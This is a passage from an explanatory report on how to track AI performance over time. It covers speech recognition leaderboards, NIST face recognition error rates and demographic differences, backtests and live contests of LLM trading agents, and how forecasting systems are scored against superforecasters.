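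The Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard is the closest thing to a common record today. As of 27 March 2026, it compared 86 models from 26 organisations on 12 datasets, according to *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025). It includes both commercial services and models anyone can download. According to *Position* (2026), the leaderboard's makers created it because existing tests relied too heavily on short English recordings and did not report how fast the systems were.

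The leaderboard applies the same text rules to every system, which removes many of the accidental differences described above. Its scoring programs are public, so someone compiling a series of results can run an older model on the current datasets and add it to the series. The leaderboard also reports how many seconds of speech a model can process per second of computing. But developers can use the same public programs and datasets to tune their models, so a high rank is weaker evidence than a good result on private recordings.

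The leaderboard has three parts, covering English, long recordings and five other languages (German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese). No model is best at everything, and the leaderboard's makers warn that no single dataset is enough. All five languages are major European ones, so the results are weak evidence of how well models handle most of the world's languages. None of the three parts isolates the effect of noise or accent, so a system could lead the English table and still do badly in a noisy kitchen or with a regional accent. Anyone compiling results would need separate tests to find out.

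Tests on new collections suggest that everyday conversation is still harder to transcribe than the standard recordings. *CASPER* (2025), a collection of spontaneous conversations, includes a test of two widely used models, Whisper-large-v3 from OpenAI and SeamlessM4T-large from Meta. Both had fairly high error rates, which the researchers attribute to hesitations, informal phrasing and remarks that depend on something said much earlier. The test covered just under two hours of speech and neither model was new, so it is limited evidence about the best systems of 2026.

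The topic and the number of speakers can affect the error rate as much as the language does. *SpokesBiz* (2023) reports that an earlier version of Whisper, tested on Polish speech, had an error rate of 15.2 per cent when one student gave a presentation at a steady pace and 26 per cent on lively podcasts in which several people talked about video games.

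## Face recognition: two kinds of error and a threshold

Testers of face recognition keep two kinds of error separate, whereas word error rate adds three kinds together. They do this because whoever runs a system can reduce one kind by allowing more of the other, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how that choice was made. When a developer claims 99.5 per cent accuracy, Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, suggest asking how large the database was and how often the system accepted the wrong person. All three work at NIST, whose tests supply most of the record.

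### Two tasks and one threshold

In *verification*, a system compares two images and decides whether they show the same person, as when a border gate compares a traveller with the photograph in a passport. In *identification*, it searches a database for the person in a photograph, as when police search their mugshots.

For both tasks, a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and a second program compares two lists and produces a *similarity score*. Every developer uses a different scale for this score, which is not a probability. Given the same two photographs of John Lennon, one program returned 7438.78 and another returned 0.38308, and both scores meant a strong match. The system's owner sets a *threshold*, and the system declares a match when the score is above it.

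The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second.

Suppose the scores for different people follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores for the same person follow a curve of the same width around 6. With Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, a threshold *t* gives

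false match rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

false non-match rate = Φ(*t* − 6)

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 4.26 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.1% |
| 4.75 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.6% |

Every row describes the same program. If someone compiling a time series used the last row for one year and the second row for the next, the false non-match rate would seem to fall from 10.6 to 0.2 per cent, although the program had not changed. A performance series therefore has to hold one error rate constant and report the other. NIST usually holds the false match rate constant.

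Identification needs a much stricter threshold because each search involves many comparisons. If a system compares a photograph separately with each of *N* people, none of whom is the right one, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − false match rate)^*N*. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 1.6 million people would produce at least one false match about 80 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 1 per cent would require a false match rate of about six in a billion. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some identification programs do not search by making a series of separate comparisons, so testers have to measure those programs' error rates directly.

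Police often use no threshold. The system returns a ranked list of candidates for a person to review, and somebody is always at the top, however weak the match. When NIST searched 12 million mugshots with a photograph of a staff member's sister, ten programs ranked the staff member first, with a weak score. A threshold could have rejected this false match, but without one the reviewer has to catch it.

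### The record from 1993

The record starts with FERET, a US government research programme that collected face photographs and tested programs on them. NIST's vendor tests followed in 2000. Grace charts the results up to 2006 at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, using data from a 2011 NIST report. The table continues the record with later tests, and its last column gives the share of true matches that the program missed.

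| Year | Task and images | Error held fixed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Verification, FERET photographs | False match rate, 1 in 1,000 | 79% |
| 1997 | Verification, FERET photographs | False match rate, 1 in 1,000 | 54% |
| 2002 | Verification, visa photographs | False match rate, 1 in 1,000 | 20% |
| 2006 | Verification, high-resolution photographs | False match rate, 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
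| 2014 | Identification, mugshots | None (ranked list) | about 4% |
| 2018 | Identification, mugshots | None (ranked list) | about 0.2% |
| 2023 | Verification, one developer | False match rate, 1 in 1,000,000 | under 0.2% |
| 2023 | Identification among 1.6 million people, one developer | False alarms in 1% of searches | under 0.3% |

The last column does not show a single trend, because the tests differed. The rise from 1 per cent in 2006 to 4 per cent in 2014 reflects a change of task. The 2018 and 2023 verification figures are almost the same, but the 2023 program had to reject strangers at a very strict threshold, while the 2018 programs only had to put the right person at the top of a list. The 2018 test was also exceptionally large, with a main image set of 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)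 Part 2*).

The two 2023 results belong to Rank One Computing, a Denver company now called ROC. At a false match rate of one in a million, its programs missed 28 per cent of true matches in 2017 and under 0.2 per cent in 2023. In identification, its miss rate fell from 31 per cent in 2018 to under 0.3 per cent in 2023. Each comparison holds the false match or false alarm rate constant, so the improvement is easier to interpret than most others in the table. But it reflects both one developer catching up and the field advancing. A record of the best results over time would start from the best program of 2017, which may have been far better than Rank One's.

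NIST now tests programs continuously, and in 2023 it renamed the project the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15 per cent in identification for a program from the Japanese company NEC.

The leading programs in the March 2026 verification update were largely the same as in January, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. ROC's new program had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate on mugshots, but came fourteenth on comparisons with faces turned by 45 degrees or more. In August 2026, another developer, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced that it had come first in a search of 12 million people. It also reported over 40 per cent fewer identification errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry made.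 NIST ran the test, but the company chose which results to publicise. A 40 per cent cut can also be small in absolute terms. If the miss rate started at 0.2 per cent, for example, the cut would prevent eight misses in 10,000 searches.

Most announcements give ranks, which are no use for tracking performance over time. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that Entrust's program rose from 289th place to 178th by January 2026. The new version beat more rivals, but anyone compiling a performance series needs the error rate, the image set and the fixed false match rate from NIST's own table.

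### Better photographs or better programs

Between 2002 and 2006 the best false non-match rate fell twentyfold, but not all of the improvement came from better software. The 2002 test used ordinary visa photographs, while the 2006 result came from high-resolution portraits taken at the University of Notre Dame. The portraits gave the programs far more detail to work with.

The two photographs of Lennon, taken about five years apart, show the effect of software alone. A 2014 program from Cogent gave them a similarity score that 48 per cent of pairs of different people would have reached. The programs from 2021 and 2022 gave scores that fewer than one such pair in two million would reach. NIST's staff picked this pair to make a point, so it only illustrates the improvement. Measuring the improvement would require running old and new programs on a large, fixed set of images.

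Cameras can lower the false non-match rate without any change to the recognition program. Dark skin reflects less light, and an ordinary digital image, with 256 levels of brightness, may not keep enough detail of an underexposed face. Some newer cameras find the face and adjust the exposure to it. Others check a photograph's quality and prompt the person to retake a poor one. The quality check lowers the false non-match rate partly by keeping difficult photographs out of the comparison, so anyone compiling results should also record the share of people the camera failed to capture.

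Error rates also depend on the mix of people in the image set. Grother and colleagues report a 2024 test in which a program from Clearview AI searched for travellers among 1.6 million people. For young people photographed again ten years later, it missed 15.5 per cent of females and 22.3 per cent of males. Recognition worked best for people aged 30 to 60. The same program would score much worse on a test set with more teenagers or longer gaps between photographs. NIST has changed its image sets over the years, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) refers readers to earlier editions for results on sets it no longer used.

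### Hidden images and how many are enough

Researchers in the 2010s often compared programs on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of about 13,000 web photographs, mostly of well-known people. Its standard test has 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of them showing the same person. In 2015 a Google program got 99.63 per cent right, with 22 errors. After that, a new record could depend on a handful of pairs, some of which might have wrong labels. Developers also had the images and the answers, so they could tune their programs to the test. Photographs of the same celebrities could easily turn up in the training data too.

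NIST avoids most of this by running developers' programs on photographs the developers never see. Under NIST (2016), each developer may submit one entry every four months in the main tracks, which makes it hard to improve a score by trial and error. This is stronger evidence than a developer's own report, but NIST had to correct some labels in its set of uncontrolled photographs. The tests also don't cover cases where the camera rejects an image, or the work of the people who review the results.

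The size of the test set limits how low a false match rate anyone can claim. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false match in *n* independent comparisons is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *p* after seeing none, that chance must be at most 5 per cent:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

Supporting a false match rate of one in a million takes about 3 million comparisons with no false matches, or about 4.7 million with one. Labeled Faces in the Wild has only 3,000 pairs of different people, so even a perfect score would support a rate no lower than about one in 1,000.

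Independent pairs are hard to obtain because each person can appear in only one. About 2,450 people with one photograph each can form 3 million pairs, but each person appears in over 2,400 of them, so one face that resembles many others could cause a cluster of false matches. Using each person only once would take 6 million people. Almost no public collection is that large, but the 2018 image set included twice as many people.

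Measuring a false non-match rate takes less data than measuring a false match rate, because false non-matches are more common. NIST's *Ongoing MINEX Evaluation Results* gives an example from fingerprints. With 125,000 comparisons between prints from the same finger, a measured rate below 0.954 per cent is enough to be 95 per cent certain that the true rate is below 1 per cent.

Even a well-measured error rate applies only to the kinds of pairs in the test. Programs from IDEMIA and Paravision gave a pair of twins scores so high that fewer than one in two million pairs of unrelated people would reach them. About 3 per cent of babies in the United States are twins or other multiples, so this exception matters. Tests on ordinary pairs also don't measure how well a program resists deception, much as KataGo's rating did not reflect its weakness to the ring attack. If two people blend their photographs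 into one passport picture, every modern program NIST has tested can match both of them to it.

### Forensic examiners and super-recognisers

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of programs with people. Both judged the same 20 pairs of faces, 12 showing the same person and 8 showing two different people. The people rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person), and the programs gave similarity scores.

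The researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair would score higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, without setting a threshold. This measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Group or program | Participants | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Program from 2017, newer version | – | 0.96 |
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
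| Forensic facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Program from 2017, older version | – | 0.85 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Program from 2016 | – | 0.76 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Program from 2015 | – | 0.68 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

Facial examiners prepare detailed comparisons that courts may use as evidence, while reviewers work faster and less rigorously. Super-recognisers are naturally exceptional at recognising faces. Everyone except the students had three months and could use tools such as image software. The examiners and reviewers worked in their own laboratories, so their conditions were close to those of real casework.

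In two years, programs went from the level of a typical student to slightly above the median examiner. The lead over the median examiner is less certain than it looks in the table, because twelve same-person pairs and eight different-person pairs can form only 96 combinations, and the difference between 0.96 and 0.93 amounts to about three of them. Thirty-five per cent of the examiners still did better than the best program, and at least one made no errors. Three of the researchers were co-inventors on a planned patent covering parts of both 2017 programs.

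The pairs were unusually hard. The researchers drew twelve from a pool that even the best students had often got wrong, and eight from a pool on which leading programs of 2006 had failed completely. The results therefore show whether people or programs do better on these difficult cases, but not how accurate either is on ordinary photographs.

An AUC also does not measure performance at a strict threshold. A test with only eight different-person pairs cannot show whether a program's false match rate is one in a million or one in a hundred. The researchers reported that examiners made confident false matches in 0.9 per cent of their judgements on different-person pairs, or about four out of 456.

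Averaging an examiner's rating with the best program's rescaled score gave a median AUC of 1, higher than combining two examiners' ratings did. People and programs apparently made different mistakes, so the programs could improve accuracy even where they did not clearly outperform the experts.

NIST later tested the programs from its continuing evaluation on the same 20 pairs. Reusing the pairs keeps the human baseline fixed, but programs soon score at or near the maximum on a set this small. Phillips and colleagues published all the pairs with their paper, so newer programs may have been trained on them.

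The human baseline also varies with the task. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers got 97 per cent right on a difficult test of face pairs, against 90 per cent for forensic examiners and 82 per cent for students. On a test modelled on the work of passport officers who review a program's list of candidates, the same groups scored 76, 69 and 46 per cent. The differences between super-recognisers and examiners could have been due to chance, but students did much worse than super-recognisers on both tests. An agency whose untrained staff review the candidates could therefore get far worse results than it would expect from the program's miss rate alone.

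### Error rates for different groups

Face recognition, like speech recognition, works better for some groups of people than for others. In 2019 NIST tested nearly 200 programs from almost 100 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. It found that false positives, meaning wrong matches between different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negatives, meaning missed matches, varied less, often by a factor below three.

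Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height can raise the rate for one group, and better photography can fix much of this. The rate of wrong matches varies between groups even when the photographs are excellent, often because a group was rare in the training images. The developer has to correct these differences in the program.

By 2024 the leading programs were much more accurate, but their error rates still differed between groups of people. Grother and colleagues cite a US program whose false non-match rate was low for every country of birth but ranged from 0.16 to 0.54 per cent. False match rates could differ by a factor of up to 1,000. They were higher for women, older people, and people from East Asia, South Asia and Africa, although some programs developed in China had their lowest rates on East Asian faces.

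NIST's summary tables, last updated on 5 March 2025, divide people into 50 groups by sex, five age bands and five regions of birth. To measure false matches, NIST compares only people of the same sex, age band and region, because two strangers who differ in all three are easy to tell apart. It sets each program's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, then reports the rates for the best and worst groups and the ratio between them.

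Fixing the overall false match rate makes programs comparable, but it does not protect the worst-affected group. If that group's false match rate is ten times too high, the operator can raise the threshold for everyone, but the program will then miss more true matches. In the bell-curve example, cutting the false match rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 raises the false non-match rate from 1.1 to 4.1 per cent. A program with smaller differences between groups would need a smaller increase in the threshold. NIST found in 2019 that the programs with the smallest differences were also among the most accurate, so developers may not have to give up accuracy to reduce these differences.

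How much these differences matter depends on the use. A phone that fails to recognise its owner usually works on the second try, but a false match in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect. Police arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face recognition searches wrongly identified them.

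## Stock picking and forecasting: scores that depend on rivals and on new events

NIST can compare a new face recognition program with older ones by testing it on photographs from 2018, because the photographs are still as hard to match as they were then. Stock picking has no such fixed test, because a trading program competes with everyone else who trades the same shares, and they change their behaviour once a method becomes known. Scores for forecasting world events are also hard to compare over time, since each year brings new questions that may be easier or harder than last year's.

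### Why a good method stops working

Suppose a program detects that certain shares tend to rise on Fridays. Its owner buys them on Thursdays, and so do other people who notice the pattern. Their buying pushes up Thursday's price, which leaves less of a rise for Friday. Eventually the program earns nothing even though its code hasn't changed, whereas a chess program from 2005 still plays as well as it did then.

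According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect all available information, so nobody can consistently beat the market by picking shares or timing purchases. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, discuss a famous apparent exception, Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway. Between 1965 and 2022 it gained an average of about 10 percentage points a year more than the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. But its lead was about 15.6 points a year up to 2002, and there was no significant difference between 2003 and 2022. The researchers think a major reason for the change is that other investors learned to imitate Buffett, though his portfolio had also become much larger.

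*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar decline in pairs trading. A pairs trader looks for two shares that usually move together, and when they drift apart, buys the cheaper one and bets against the other. One study tested the method on 40 years of prices, and a later study that extended the data to 48 years found that the profits had declined.

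Trading results can stay flat while the programs improve quickly, because all investors together own the whole market, so their average return before costs equals the market's. If every trader switched to a better program tomorrow, the average trader would still earn the market's return before costs.

### Excess return and its noise

*Excess return* is an investment return above that of a stated benchmark, after allowing for risk. The allowance matters because anyone can earn more than the market in a good year by taking bigger risks. A common way to make it uses a number called beta (*β*), which measures how strongly an investment moves with the market:

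excess return = (fund return − safe return) − *β* × (market return − safe return)

Suppose a fund earns 12 per cent in a year when the market earns 10 per cent and government bills earn 3 per cent. If the fund's beta is 1.2, its risk alone would explain a return of 3 + 1.2 × 7 = 11.4 per cent. The fund beat the market by two percentage points, but its excess return, which investors call *alpha*, is only 0.6 points. Trading costs also reduce returns, so a program that finds tiny gains by trading constantly can predict prices correctly and still lose money.

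Even a real excess return is very hard to see, because returns vary so much from year to year. Take a program whose true excess return is 2 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 6 per cent. The usual test divides the average by its standard error, which gives the *t*-statistic:

*t* = 2 / (6 / √years) = √years / 3

Statisticians generally want *t* to reach about 2 before they rule out luck, and on average this program would need 36 years.

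| True excess return per year | Years until *t* is expected to reach 2 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 144 |
| 2% | 36 |
| 4% | 9 |
| 8% | just over 2 |

The program would have only about an even chance of passing the test after 36 years, and would need about 71 years for an 80 per cent chance. Using monthly figures doesn't shorten the wait, because the smaller average return in each period offsets the benefit of having more periods. Few trading programs survive unchanged for ten years, and the market changes in that time too.

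### Funds and the M6 competition

Returns from hedge funds that let a machine trade are hard to use as a record of progress, because a fund has little reason to explain how it trades and an outsider can't easily tell which funds to count. An index of funds that trade by computer rules is a rough substitute, although many of those rules are simple and would hardly count as AI. One such index, HFRI Macro: Systematic Diversified, returned 2.35 per cent a year over ten years, with a yearly standard deviation of 7.71 per cent, according to UBS's hedge fund bulletin for March 2026 (UBS, 2026).

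Whether that is a poor result depends on the benchmark. Over the ten years to February 2026, world shares returned 13.28 per cent a year and three-month US government bills 2.23 per cent, according to the previous month's bulletin from UBS (2026). The funds fell far behind shares, but shares are the wrong comparison because many of the funds trade bonds, currencies and commodities and bet on falls as well as rises. The funds as a group beat the bills by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The 95 per cent margin of error on that lead is nearly five points either way, so ten years of data can't distinguish a good group of funds from a bad one.

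Funds listed on a stock exchange are easier to check because they publish a price every trading day, but their returns are still noisy. A listed fund with nine years of returns and the 6 per cent deviation used above would have a margin of error of about four percentage points a year.

A competition can at least give everybody the same task. In the M6 competition, which ran for a year from early 2022, teams made forecasts and investments for 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. Every four weeks, twelve times in all, each team estimated the probability that each asset's return would rank in the top fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on, and stated how much it would invest in each asset. The organisers compared the forecasts with a benchmark that gave every fifth the same probability, and the investments with one that held all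 100 assets equally. They judged investments by return divided by its variability.

Of the 163 teams that entered from the start, 38 forecast better than the benchmark, 47 invested better and 11 did both. No team's investments beat the benchmark's in all twelve periods. Forecasting skill and investment success were almost unrelated across the teams, with a correlation of 0.04.

A small group of teams returned about 30 per cent over the year, while the benchmark returned 0.5 per cent. Makridakis and colleagues treat such results as a sign that top performers can beat the market, though they acknowledge that one year is too short to separate skill from luck. The published scores correspond to the year's total return divided by the standard deviation of daily returns. On that scale, luck alone over about 240 trading days would give a spread of about 15, and the teams' scores had a spread of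 9.8. Luck alone could therefore explain these scores, though this is only a rough check, because teams with similar holdings rise and fall together, which narrows the spread. M6 is also weak evidence about machines in particular, since teams were free to mix programs with their own judgement.

### Testing a strategy on the past

Waiting 36 years is impractical, so most research on trading programs uses a *backtest*, which simulates how a program would have done on past prices. Backtests produce long records quickly, but three errors can make a useless program look good.

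*Look-ahead bias* is the error of testing a prediction method with information that was not available at the time of the prediction. For example, a trading simulation that starts in 2004 but chooses among today's S&P 500 companies is picking from companies already known to have succeeded. Contamination can cause the same error in tests of language models, because their training data may describe events from the test period.

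*Survivorship bias* arises when a test leaves out companies or funds that failed. Li and colleagues cite estimates that it distorts annual returns by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, and the upper figure would be nearly half of a 2 per cent excess return. The third error is repeated testing. If someone tries 100 worthless strategies on independent data, each has about a 2.5 per cent chance of producing a *t*-statistic above 1.96. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or 92 per cent, so a researcher who publishes only the best result will probably present a worthless strategy as a successful one.

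Several studies of language models as traders were vulnerable to all three errors. One covered three stocks for three months, and another covered five stocks for six months. Li and colleagues built a testing system called FINSABER to see whether the reported gains would last. It covers 2000 to 2024, includes companies that later left the stock market, and gives each strategy only the news, filings and prices from before the date in question.

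The researchers first repeated earlier tests of two trading systems based on language models, FinMem and FinAgent, on well-known shares between October 2022 and April 2023. The original study had reported that FinMem gained 61.8 per cent on Tesla, but in the repeat it gained 19.9 per cent with one OpenAI model and 5.3 per cent with another. An exact repeat was impossible because earlier studies had left out details such as trading costs. The researchers then extended the period to up to twenty years, and finally used fixed rules to choose shares from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time.

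| Test | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, six months, total return | −20.5% | 19.9% | 29.1% |
| Netflix, six months, total return | 43.1% | 32.5% | 7.5% |
| Tesla, up to 20 years, per year | 37.8% | 42.2% | 59.8% |
| Netflix, up to 20 years, per year | 23.9% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Five shares at random, 2004–2024, per year | 6.7% | −0.1% | 4.5% |
| Recent winners, 2004–2024, per year | 9.9% | 3.6% | 14.0% |

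The six-month rows use the smaller OpenAI model. With randomly chosen shares, buying and holding did better than both systems, although someone who had tested only Tesla would have concluded that language models are excellent investors.

FinAgent's 14.0 per cent on recent winners is at best a weak exception. Its Sharpe ratio (return above the safe rate, divided by volatility) was 0.10 there, compared with 0.38 for buying and holding. Its estimated alpha was 6.6 per cent, with a *p*-value of 0.35, so luck alone would produce a result at least this far from zero about a third of the time. Both systems were too cautious in years when the market rose strongly and too bold when it fell. FinMem also traded far too much, and its commission costs were five to nine times FinAgent's.

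The models' training data may have covered some of these years, but that would have helped them, so it can't explain why they did badly. The result is limited because FINSABER tested only two systems, built on models that are now well out of date.

A newer simulation had similar results, though this report relies on a second-hand account of it. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a test at Tsinghua University in which ten models traded Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to April 2026. The researchers removed names and other identifying details so that the models couldn't recall what had happened to the companies. Five models beat the main Chinese index. The best, Qwen 3.6 Plus, returned 85.3 per cent, against 36.9 per cent for the index.

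The researchers then subtracted the part of each return that came from general tendencies in the portfolio, such as a preference for a type of company that happened to do well. The remainder was highest for Claude Opus 4.7, at 0.2 per cent in total, and negative for the other nine models. On these figures, an 85 per cent return involved no skill at picking individual shares. Klement calls this a 16-month test, but the stated dates cover 27 months, so anyone recording the result should check the original study.

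### Live contests between language models

A live contest removes look-ahead bias, because future prices can't be in a model's training data. In autumn 2025, the start-up Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, giving six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports the results.

| Model | Profit or loss on $10,000 |
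|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet (Anthropic) | −$3,081 |
| Grok (xAI) | −$4,531 |
| Gemini (Google) | −$5,671 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | −$6,267 |

Together the models lost 28 per cent of their money. A week before the end, on 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled theirs, and if the contest had stopped then, it would have been reported as AI models beating the market. Fees also affected the results. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees in a fortnight, about a sixth of its starting money.

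Nof1 later ran four two-week contests in trading US technology shares, each with eight models. Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. The best result came from Grok 4.20, which made 158 trades in a contest where Qwen made 1,418. The article also cites the blog Flat Circle, which followed 11 such contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

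These contests are weak evidence that a model has or lacks skill. In two weeks, the program with a true excess return of 2 per cent a year would be expected to beat the market by about 0.08 per cent, while chance would move its result by about 1.2 per cent either way. The headline figures also compare the models' returns with zero rather than with a benchmark of equal risk, so a model could make a profit in a rising market while doing worse than an index fund.

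The set-up also held the models back. In the cryptocurrency contest they had to work from columns of numbers, which Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, admits language models handle poorly. He thinks a model needs elaborate supporting software and data to have any chance. The repeated heavy losses and excessive trading suggest that the models of the time could not trade sensibly on their own, but they don't show how well a better-equipped system could do.

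Some machine forecasters have made money by betting on events instead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, had gained 6 per cent since June on $100,000 at Kalshi, a market where people bet on questions such as who will win an election. A developer at another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. People heard about this return, and not about the many accounts that lost their stakes, because it was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history.

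Profits from betting also depend on who else is betting. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If that happens, a forecaster whose accuracy stays the same will earn less, so accuracy needs to be measured separately from profit.

### Scoring a forecast with the Brier score

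Most tests of event forecasting use yes-or-no questions, which forecasters answer with a probability. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, as *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test of that name, points out.

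*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives an example of such a question: will the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 exceed 0.6 per cent? A forecaster who says 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the answer is yes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is no.

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70 per cent, the expected score for each possible answer is as follows.

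| Stated probability | Expected score if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 |

Exaggerating to 90 per cent scores as badly as claiming to know nothing. But a good average score can still hide overconfidence. A forecaster who is very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones may score well even if events given a 95 per cent chance happen only 85 per cent of the time. Anyone weighing a risk against a cost would want to know that, so a record should also show how often events happened at each stated probability.

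Some recent results use the *Brier Index*, a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) defines it as 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score). Perfect forecasts score 100, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 50. Brier scores and Brier Index values can't go in the same column, but either can be converted to the other.

### Easy years and hard years

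Raw Brier scores from different years are not comparable, because they depend on how often the listed events happen. If half of the events happen in one year, a forecaster who knows only that overall rate would answer 50 per cent to everything and score 0.25. If only 5 per cent happen in another year, the same forecaster would answer 5 per cent to everything and score 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475, which is about four-fifths lower with no gain in skill.

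The choice of topics has a similar effect within a single year. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports tests of one system on a 498-question version of ForecastBench and on 322 questions that leave out sport and weather. Any difference between the system's average scores on the two sets may be due to the questions.

ForecastBench deals with this by estimating how difficult each question was. It subtracts that estimate from the forecaster's Brier score and adds back the average difficulty:

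adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

Suppose the average difficulty is 0.15. A score of 0.20 on a hard question with a difficulty of 0.25 becomes 0.10. A score of 0.08 on an easy question with a difficulty of 0.05 becomes 0.18. The second forecast had the better raw score, but it was worse than expected for such an easy question. ForecastBench ranked systems by the adjusted score until March 2026, when it switched to a Brier Index based on the same adjustment. The adjusted scores are only as accurate as the difficulty estimates, and comparing different years requires some forecasters or models that link them, much as a chess rating list requires programs that have played on both sides of a gap.

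Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares forecasters on identical questions. To calculate a head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability one side gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other side gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. If machines gave the outcome 60 per cent and a human team gave it 80 per cent, the machines score 100 × ln(0.6 / 0.8) ≈ −29. A question's difficulty largely cancels out because both sides face the same question. But the score has meaning only relative to the opponents. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from Astral Codex Ten, argues that because a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is no achievement, any forecasting score has meaning only in comparison with known groups of people.

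Live questions also take time to settle. Some researchers avoid the wait by asking about events that are already over and restricting the system to information from before a chosen date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* uses this method, which is open to the same look-ahead bias as a backtest of a trading program. For example, a search may return an old web page that somebody updated after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses, found that most claims of machines matching the best human forecasters had come from such tests, and that nobody had reliably reproduced those results on large sets of live questions. Results from live questions, which are much better evidence, have since narrowed the gap.

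### How close machines are to the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares models with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting events. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

In July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, combines several language models with software that breaks up each question and searches for recent news. On questions from prediction markets, it ranked above the median superforecaster forecast, which the institute says no model had done before. AI systems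 had already matched superforecasters in May on questions that ForecastBench generates from regularly published data, such as economic statistics, where looking up past rates helps a lot.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested whether it could reject the hypothesis that a system was as accurate as the superforecasters. It could not do so for Cassi (*p* = 0.41) or for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (*p* about 0.15). There could still be a real gap that was too small for the test to detect.

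The bigger weakness is the human baseline. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so people and machines have answered different questions about different years. Comparing them depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment, which the institute warns becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should improve the comparison more than further machine results alone would.

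Metaculus has a fresher comparison, because its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions as the bots at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten Pros with the combined forecasts of leading bots on 99 questions. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so lucky answers to these 99 could not affect the selection. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

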